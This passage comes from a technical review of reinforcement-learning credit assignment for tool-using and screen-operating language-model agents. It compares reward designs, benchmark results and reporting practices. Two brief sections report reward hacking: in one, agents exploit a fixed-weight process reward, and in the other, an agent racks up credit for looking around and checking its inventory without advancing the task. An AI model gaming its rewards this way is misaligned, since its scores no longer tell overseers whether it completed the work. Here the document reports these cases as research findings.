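More feedback might help even if it isn't tied to particular steps. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check for common sense, such as not inventing hotels, and for hard constraints, such as the budget.

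The study compared four rewards. The dense reward sums the share of checks passed in each category and adds a bonus for each category passed in full. The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses for complete categories and for success, and the sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The fourth, a curriculum, starts with the dense reward and moves to the sparse one during training. A plan that passes every common-sense check and three of four hard constraints would earn 2.75 under the dense reward, 1 under the semi-sparse reward and 0 under the sparse reward.

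All the models first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which averaged 9.2 tool calls each. They then trained with GRPO on 1,000 synthetic requests, in groups of eight rollouts. The set-up was the same apart from the reward. Wu and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 travel requests and on seven sets of factual questions to be answered by searching Wikipedia.

| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
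|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the curriculum, that the 7-billion-parameter model does best with the dense reward, and that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient. The last conclusion is stronger than the results justify. The sparse reward never came first, but it was only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points behind the best reward, and it beat two of the three alternatives with the smallest and largest models. On 1,000 tasks, the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone, before counting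 variation between training runs.

The initial imitation training probably made the sparse reward more useful. Before it, the models almost never succeeded, so nearly every group would have contained eight failures and given GRPO no learning signal. At the success rates after imitation, and assuming all tasks were equally hard, about 56% of the smallest model's groups and 17% of the largest model's would have contained only failures at the start of GRPO training.

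The results on factual questions don't track reward density either. Wu and colleagues blame overly dense rewards for the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 41.9% to 36.7%. But the sparse reward also lowered its score, to 38.7%, and only the semi-sparse reward raised it. With the smallest model, every reward improved on imitation, and the curriculum gave the smallest improvement.

The choice of training tasks had a larger effect than the choice of reward. With the curriculum, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% on travel planning when trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture.

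All four rewards score the finished plan, and GRPO applies that score to the whole trajectory. A search that found the right hotel therefore gets the same credit as a search in the same trajectory that found nothing. The study is evidence about partial credit for an outcome, not about credit for individual steps.

Rewarding individual steps as well as the outcome can make training worse. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), outcome rewards alone raised a video-editing agent's score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a process reward with a fixed weight gave lower scores than outcome rewards alone on every type of task except fine cutting. When the weight declined during training, the overall score rose to 0.447, and the score for fine cutting was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome rewards alone. The paper links the harm from the fixed weight to agents exploiting the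 process reward and completing fewer tasks. It also tested OPSD, which uses privileged information in training. The score was 0.277 when this information was a reference answer and 0.044 when it was a suggestion for every turn.

### Computation, tuning and what papers report

The obvious control for methods that run extra rollouts is to give GRPO the same number. In tests of PROVER, by Jung and colleagues, neither extra rollouts nor checks of random segments produced the method's gain.

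The training set-up can matter as much as the credit method. GACA's main comparison is between its own 96.88% on ALFWorld and the 72.8% that GRPO scored in the original GiGPO experiments. But GACA's own control, which used only trajectory-level credit, reached 85.94% after up to 300 updates instead of 150. So more than half of the 24-point gap is between two set-ups that both used only trajectory-level credit.

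Zhang audited 42 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 that propose credit assignment methods for language models, checking how often they provide the information needed to spot such problems.

| What the papers report | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a matched trajectory-level method | 40 yes, 2 no |
| Ablation of the credit assignment itself | 39 yes, 3 no |
| Same model, data and budget for the baseline | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
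| Extra cost of assigning credit | 21 measured, 2 by a numerical proxy, 12 in words only, 6 not reported, 1 not applicable |
| Uncertainty | 10 repeated the training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 1 resampled the evaluation results, 1 gave only a significance test, 2 unclear, 21 not reported |

Almost all the papers include an ablation, but fewer than half fully match the budgets and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. If each variant is trained only once, a gain of 2 points could be luck. Repeating only the evaluation doesn't solve this, because it measures how much one trained agent's score varies, not how much the agent would differ after another training run. GACA's reported spread of 0.64 points comes from repeating only the evaluation.

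Papers on reasoning repeated training less often (1 of 15) than papers on agents (9 of 27). The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the field. A missing entry also doesn't mean that a method fails. Zhang found no systematic answer to whether, for a fixed budget, many rollouts with crude credit work better than fewer with precise credit. PROVER's control, published later, provides an answer for one method on fairly short tasks.

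### Asking a model whether each step made progress

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, make the boldest claim for step-level credit. They use Jev 1.13, a closed commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. It reads the task, the log of a finished rollout and the outcome, then gives the probability p that each step made progress. The step's credit is

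c = (p − mean p over the group's steps) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

and the trainer adds w × c to the advantage from GRPO or another method. The policy is a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows success rates without and with this credit.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
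| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO on ALFWorld is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in all three training runs. One reason is that the credit still distinguishes between steps when every rollout in a group fails, as happened in 9 of the 16 groups in the first iteration. In those groups, steps where the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top-scoring tenth. The scoring cost less than $20 per run and took under 2% of the training time.

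The gain shrinks to about 5 points on ALFWorld when the base method already assigns step-level credit, and on WebShop the gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are within the variation between runs. Comparisons at repeated states therefore seem to provide much of what the decision model contributes.

To test whether any step-level signal would be enough, Fan and colleagues replaced the model that assigned credit with a rule. The rule gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 72.1% with the model's credit, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 11.4% with the rule. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned credit but did nothing for the task. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are very large. The content of the signal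 clearly matters, though the paper doesn't test what happens when the model's scores are shuffled among steps.

The method also needs more human knowledge than its title suggests. The ALFWorld question includes a description of what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent has not yet searched, so some of the gain may come from this advice about how to search. On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored below average and browsing scored above it. As a result, purchases in a pilot run fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind and lowering w from 1 to 0.3.

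Giving the decision model the outcome could lead it to assign credit wrongly in tasks where luck affects the result. The WebShop question includes an instruction to treat the purchased product as the right one to open if the episode succeeded. That is reasonable in WebShop because the same purchase always gets the same result. In the key-and-door task, a similar instruction would credit the lucky agent for leaving the key behind.

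Fan and colleagues also found that the widely used training code for WebShop shuffles the shopping goals differently for training and validation, so 91% of the validation goals also occur in training. To their knowledge, this affects the published results from that code as well as their own. When they trained on a properly separated set, with one run per method, the gain over GRPO was 7.8 points instead of 13.1.

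Changing what the agent sees can affect scores just as much. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), the GraphGPO paper, found ALFWorld's default observations incomplete and added the agent's location and the objects it holds. Its WebShop pages also mark the buttons and list earlier clicks. When Fan and colleagues ran GRPO with these WebShop pages, it scored 65.8% instead of 59.1%, a larger gain than several refinements of GiGPO have produced.

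### Larger models and longer tasks

The best ALFWorld scores are now so high that the benchmark can barely distinguish good methods. GACA, with a 7-billion-parameter model, succeeds 98.18% of the time, which means two or three failures in 128 tasks. ALFWorld episodes are also short compared with those of real agents. By the end of training, agents in Fan and colleagues' experiments averaged 12 to 16 steps, except those trained with GRPO alone, which took about 27. WebShop allows at most 15 steps. According to Zhang, current credit methods are tested on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than many software tasks take.

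In theory, finer credit should become more valuable as tasks get longer, because every irrelevant step adds noise to an update that credits all steps equally. Zhang conjectures that the best use of a budget therefore shifts towards precise credit. But longer tasks also make credit harder to estimate, since states repeat less often and judges have more steps to choose from.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Wu and colleagues compared GRPO with two variants, one that filters out uninformative groups of rollouts and one that branches where the model is uncertain. At 1.5 billion parameters, the variants raised success on travel planning from 30.1% to 36.9% and 37.5%. At 7 billion, both did more than 4 points worse than GRPO's 62.8%. The variants change exploration rather than credit, but the results show that the ranking of training methods can reverse with less than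 a fivefold increase in model size. Step-level signals have still helped larger agents, including DRACO's with 27 billion parameters and TRACE's with 30 billion.

Plain outcome rewards can also work in large models. Zhang cites DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned extended mathematical reasoning through GRPO with a reward only for correct answers. Its solutions to competition problems averaged about 23,000 tokens, far longer than the answers in *DeepSeekMath*, though the model worked by itself and did not have to deal with a changing environment.

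None of these experiments shows whether step-level credit improves on outcome rewards in the largest agents of 2026. For *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers commonly create step-level signals when outcomes are uninformative. They warn that their collection under-represents unpublished industrial work and systems described only in technical reports. It may therefore miss what the developers of the largest agents do. They also point out that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent could score better on individual steps without completing more tasks.

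## Whether trajectory context helps or harms single-step skills

Training on whole trajectories might help an agent finish more tasks and still make it worse at a single step, such as finding the right button on a given screen. Even a small loss would matter over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair mistakes, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. From this, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length of task that the agent completes with probability s:

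H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps, compared with about 34 at 98%.

### Two meanings of trajectory context

"Trajectory context" can mean the history the model reads before it acts, such as earlier screenshots, actions and reasoning, or a training signal computed from the whole attempt. A trainer can change either without changing the other, as the table shows for agents that operate a screen.

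| Training method | History the model reads | What determines an action's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on recordings | the expert's | the expert's action on that screen |
| Step-wise offline reinforcement learning | the expert's | whether the action matches the expert's |
| SOLAR-RL | apparently the expert's | the quality of the whole chain |
| UI-S1 | the model's own, with patches | matches at this step and later ones |
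| Online training on outcomes | the model's own | whether the attempt succeeded |

Researchers can test whether a method preserves single-step skill by measuring accuracy on individual screens before and after trajectory-level training. Both tests need the same screens, history and scoring rule, and the screens should come from tasks outside the training data. The first test should use the checkpoint at which trajectory-level training began, because gains from an earlier stage could otherwise hide a later loss. It also helps to report accuracy separately for each kind of action, because better typing can hide worse clicking in the average.

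### One base model, four kinds of training

*UI-S1* (Lu et al.) comes close to such a test. It compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba: supervised training, step-wise reinforcement learning with GRPO, the paper's own trajectory method, and supervised training followed by the trajectory method.

Two of the single-step tests, GUI Odyssey and AndroidControl-High, show the model a screen from a recorded phone task and compare its action with the recorded one. Both score the type of action, its location on the screen (*grounding*) and the success of the whole step. Another, ScreenSpot, asks the model to find an element described in words. AndroidWorld instead tests the model on 116 complete tasks in live apps. All figures are percentages.

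| Test | Base | Supervised | Step-wise RL | Trajectory method | Supervised, then trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI Odyssey, step success | 52.4 | 43.2 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| GUI Odyssey, action type | 67.4 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| GUI Odyssey, grounding | 56.3 | 61.5 | 50.2 | 58.9 | 61.7 |
| AndroidControl-High, step success | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| AndroidControl-High, action type | 62.2 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 77.6 | 79.9 |
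| AndroidControl-High, grounding | 72.5 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 28.7 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| AndroidWorld, task success | 14.9 | 21.7 | 15.7 | 30.4 | 34.0 |

Every method improved step success on AndroidControl-High, as expected, since AndroidControl also supplied training data. GUI Odyssey did not, so it is a better test of whether the model kept its single-step skill. The two methods that trained on each step separately lowered step success there, supervised training by 9.2 points and step-wise reinforcement learning by 3.7, while the trajectory method raised it by 3.9.

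The supervised model's score on GUI Odyssey fell only because it chose the wrong type of action more often, while its grounding improved by 5.2 points. Some of the drop may reflect a change in habits rather than skill. These tests accept only the recorded action, so a model that has learned the habits of one group of demonstrators could score worse on another group's recordings.

The trajectory method had one small loss, in grounding on AndroidControl-High, which fell from 72.5% to 71.3%, or from 74.3% to 73.4% counting from the supervised model. Step-wise reinforcement learning lost 4.3 points there and 6.1 on GUI Odyssey.

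If the training in the last column started from the supervised model in the table, trajectory training raised that model's step success on GUI Odyssey from 43.2% to 59.5%, which is higher than the trajectory method reached from the base model. In that case, the supervised stage probably had not erased the skill that the model seemed to have lost.

These results don't show that outcome rewards preserve single-step skill. UI-S1 rewards each match with the expert and passes part of that reward back to earlier steps, so the model practises single steps throughout training. The comparison also changes the history and the training signal together, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

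Lu and colleagues list two AndroidWorld scores for the untrained model, 22.0% and 14.9%, so they report a gain of 12.0 points in one place and 19.1 in another. The 14.9% score is the fairer baseline because it uses the same prompt as their trained models.

### How well step accuracy predicts task success

Step-wise reinforcement learning raised step success on AndroidControl-High by 6.3 points but solved only about one more of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. On 150 live web tasks, it lowered the success rate from 28.8% to 19.8%. The gap between single-step accuracy and task completion is even clearer for AgentCPM-GUI, an agent from another group. It beats the final UI-S1 model on single steps, with 69.2% against 68.2% on AndroidControl-High and 75.0% against 59.5% on GUI Odyssey. Yet it completes 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 34.0% for UI-S1.

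Lu and colleagues therefore built a test called semi-online performance (SOP) from AndroidControl's recordings. The model continues from its own earlier outputs, and the attempt ends at the first action that differs from the expert's. The score averages the share of each task completed and the share of tasks completed in full. Across the models they compared, SOP scores explained 93.4% of the variation (R²) in AndroidWorld success, compared with 47.0% for AndroidControl-High scores and 39.8% for GUI Odyssey scores.

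The gap looks smaller if we include more models. Across the nine models and variants in the paper's tables with scores on all three benchmarks, the R² for predicting AndroidWorld scores is about 0.71 with SOP and 0.50 with AndroidControl-High. SOP is still the better predictor, but five of the nine are versions of the same base model, so neither figure is precise.

It is also unclear why SOP predicts better. It gives the model its own history, but it also scores unbroken runs of correct steps instead of averaging over separate steps, as AndroidControl-High does. Two models with the same average can complete different numbers of tasks. If one makes a single error in every task and the other makes all its errors in a few hard tasks, only the second completes any. Scoring unbroken runs with the expert's history in the prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's own history.

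An ablation of UI-S1 separates the two meanings of context by keeping the model's own history and changing only the discount γ, which determines how much later matches count towards an action's return. Lu and colleagues tried γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 with nine combinations of other settings, and 0.5 did better in all nine. On average, the model completed 27.2% of a task before its first mismatch with γ = 0.5, compared with 22.3% with γ = 0, and it completed 14.4% of tasks in full, compared with 11.5%. Counting later matches therefore helps even when the history stays the same. The ablation doesn't report single-step accuracy, so it doesn't show which part of the method improved the scores on GUI Odyssey.

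### SOLAR-RL's claim about forgetting

Zhou and colleagues trained SOLAR-RL from the same base model. The table shows SOLAR-RL's single-step scores as percentages, averaged over four runs. The model receives a simple instruction for the current step in AndroidControl-Low, but only the overall goal in AndroidControl-High.

| Test | Base | SOLAR-RL |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl-Low, step success | 85.05 | 88.57 |
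| AndroidControl-Low, action type | 94.61 | 93.24 |
| AndroidControl-High, step success | 61.40 | 69.27 |
| AndroidControl-High, action type | 73.46 | 79.19 |
| GUI Odyssey, exact match | 47.92 | 68.20 |
| GUI Odyssey, action type | 61.89 | 87.60 |

SOLAR-RL scored below the base model only on action-type accuracy on AndroidControl-Low. If a step can succeed only when its action type is right, the base model completed 89.9% of the steps for which it chose the right type (85.05 / 94.61), and SOLAR-RL completed 95.0%. Training therefore made the model slightly worse at choosing the type of action, which the overall success rate alone would not show, but better at the details, such as where to click.

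SOLAR-RL's 20-point gain on GUI Odyssey is weaker evidence than UI-S1's 7-point gain, because SOLAR-RL's training data came partly from GUI Odyssey. The two papers' scores also aren't directly comparable. They report 61.40% and 52.7% for the same untrained model on AndroidControl-High, so differences in test set-up alone can change a score by almost 9 points.

SOLAR-RL trains first on single actions and then on whole chains of actions. Zhou and colleagues claim that their method reduces the forgetting of skills during the second stage. Their evidence includes the training reward for pressing the Back button, which an agent needs to leave a wrong screen. This reward swings up and down under GRPO with a sparse reward for the whole chain, but under SOLAR-RL it soon rises above 0.8 and stays there. Averaged over all actions, GRPO's reward rises at first and then collapses after about 600 of the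 650 training steps, while SOLAR-RL's levels off at about 0.75. GRPO's reward for declaring a task finished also drops late in training, but the two methods differ little on clicks.

GRPO's collapse is evidence that a sparse trajectory-level reward can damage single-step skill, since the model got worse at actions it had performed better earlier in the same run. But the collapse was in rewards on training tasks, and the curves on held-out AndroidControl tasks look different. After the single-action stage, GRPO levelled off at a success rate of 66% to 67% on tasks of 6 to 13 steps, while SOLAR-RL reached about 70%. On tasks of 14 steps or more, GRPO hovered between 58% and 60%, and SOLAR-RL peaked at about 66%. GRPO mostly stopped improving on the held-out tasks, so there was little forgetting for SOLAR-RL to prevent.

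None of these results compare the model before and after SOLAR-RL. The base model's scores come from before both training stages, so the first stage could account for any part of the improvement. To support the claim about forgetting, Zhou and colleagues would need to test each kind of action on held-out screens after the first stage and again after the second. Their evidence does support the claim that SOLAR-RL trains more stably than GRPO with a sparse reward.

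### When the history contains the model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied how history affects accuracy in a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Apart from two 4-billion-parameter models, all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

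Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, which they attribute to context length. It was lower still when the history contained more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors.

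Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models trained to reason at length before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes and could execute far more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, when it did not write out its reasoning, failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100.

A screen agent has an advantage over a model that keeps a running total, because the next screenshot may reveal its mistake. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a desktop agent that reads its full history of up to 15 screenshots. In one example, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked the superscript button by mistake, noticed the result and pressed Ctrl+Z. Its success rate on this task rose from 25% to 62.5% with training. Seeing an error can therefore help an agent recover, even if a history full of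 errors makes further errors more likely.

More visual history generally seems to help. UI-S1 did better when it kept several earlier screenshots, and its final version keeps two. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mobile-Agent-v3* that their agent's success on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose steadily with the number of past screenshots. They suggest that the agent can identify changes by comparing successive screens and can detect when it keeps making the same mistake. Both results measure task completion, so they don't show whether the agent also became more accurate on a given screen.

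The style of the reasoning in the history matters too. When UI-S1 replaces a wrong action with the expert's, it can leave the reasoning for that step blank or generate it with a model. With 1,000 training samples and at most one replacement per rollout, success on AndroidWorld was 34.0% with blank reasoning, 31.4% with reasoning from the agent's own model, and 24.6% with reasoning from another model. Without any replacements it was 30.0%. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop with another model's reasoning to the mismatch between the two models' styles.

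UI-S1 doesn't address self-conditioning, though, since its patches overwrite detected mistakes. SOP doesn't test for it either, because it stops at the first mismatch.

Reasoning may protect an agent from its past errors, but it can come with weaker single-step skills. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, released agents with and without reasoning. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning version completed more live web tasks on Online-Mind2Web (48.6% against 41.7%) and slightly more tasks on AndroidWorld (71.6% against 69.0%). But it scored much lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on high-resolution screens (57.6% against 71.1%). The two versions may also have been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, an agent can evidently be much worse at one single-step skill without completing fewer tasks.

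### Why some training preserves earlier skills

One explanation concerns how far training moves the model from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this distance on the new task by the *KL divergence*, which for a single state is

KL = Σ π₀(a) ln [π₀(a) / π(a)]

where π₀ is the policy before training, π is the policy after it, and the sum runs over all actions. In the key-and-door task, raising the probability of taking the key from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.51. Reinforcement learning has no reason, on average, to change the choice of corridor. But if the trainer has the agent imitate an expert who always goes left, and the probability of going left also rises to 0.9, the two choices have a total divergence of 1.02. The agent has moved twice as far without opening the door any more often.

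Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tested earlier abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 preserved these abilities much better than supervised training. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

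It explained 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where the researchers could also test the cause. A network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the right kind. Many sets of labels were therefore correct, and the researchers could calculate which set required the least change. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the benefit seems to come from staying close to the original policy, which reinforcement learning tends to do because it learns from the model's own attempts (*on-policy* training).

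This explanation fits only part of the evidence on screen agents. As it predicts, supervised training lowered the GUI Odyssey score of UI-S1's base model more than step-wise reinforcement learning did. But step-wise training also lowered the score, even though the model learned from its own actions. The reward may be the reason, because if only the expert's action counts as correct, the agent has to change its choice of action however it is trained. UI-S1's trajectory method uses a similar matching rule, though, and it improved the score. Measuring each trained model's KL divergence from the base model would show whether the trajectory method kept the model closer to the base or improved it for another reason.

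GRPO's collapse in the SOLAR-RL experiments is further evidence that on-policy training can fail. A likely cause is noisy trajectory-level credit, which penalizes even the correct steps of a failed attempt.

Different kinds of training can also interfere with each other. If the gradients of two tasks point in partly opposite directions, a small gradient step on one makes the other worse. Xu and colleagues saw performance fluctuate when they mixed phone and desktop tasks during reinforcement learning. Training on phone tasks first, then on desktop tasks, was steadier. Trajectory-level and single-step training might conflict in the same way, but this experiment compared platforms and didn't test that.

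### Training single steps first

Ye and colleagues train their agent on single steps before whole tasks. It first learns to locate elements on a screen and practises individual actions taken from good recordings. It then attempts complete tasks in live environments, with trajectory-level credit. One reason for this order is that an agent that almost never succeeds learns very little from outcome rewards. SOLAR-RL follows the same order, and UI-S1 did best when supervised training came first.

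The order alone doesn't prevent a later loss. In the last stage, Ye and colleagues' agent improved from 27.1% to 34.9% on OSWorld-Verified, with at most 15 steps per task. When they removed the store of past successes that the trainer uses if a whole group fails, success peaked at about 31.5% and then declined. They explain that small changes in the policy can abruptly change success on long tasks. If every task needed 15 independent steps, step accuracy would only have to rise from 91.7% to 93.2% to produce the whole improvement. A single-step test would therefore need to be precise to within about a percentage point to detect a change that matters.

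The version that scored 34.9% had extra training for desktops. The general version scored 29.4%, and it also produced the agent's 66.4% on AndroidWorld, so we can't tell from these scores whether the desktop training made the agent worse on phones.

The *ARPO* experiments did check whether training harmed performance on other tasks, but they measured only whole tasks. The agent trained on 32 desktop tasks and was also tested on 96 others. GRPO raised the number of training tasks solved from 14 to 22, but the number of other tasks solved fell from 53 to 50. With a store of past successes, the agent solved 26 of the training tasks and 54 of the others. On the 96 other tasks, a loss of three or a gain of one from the original 53 is within the noise, so training on outcomes neither clearly harmed nor helped the agent on tasks it hadn't practised. An agent could get the same totals after losing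 some single-step skills and improving at others, so the test on individual screens is still needed.
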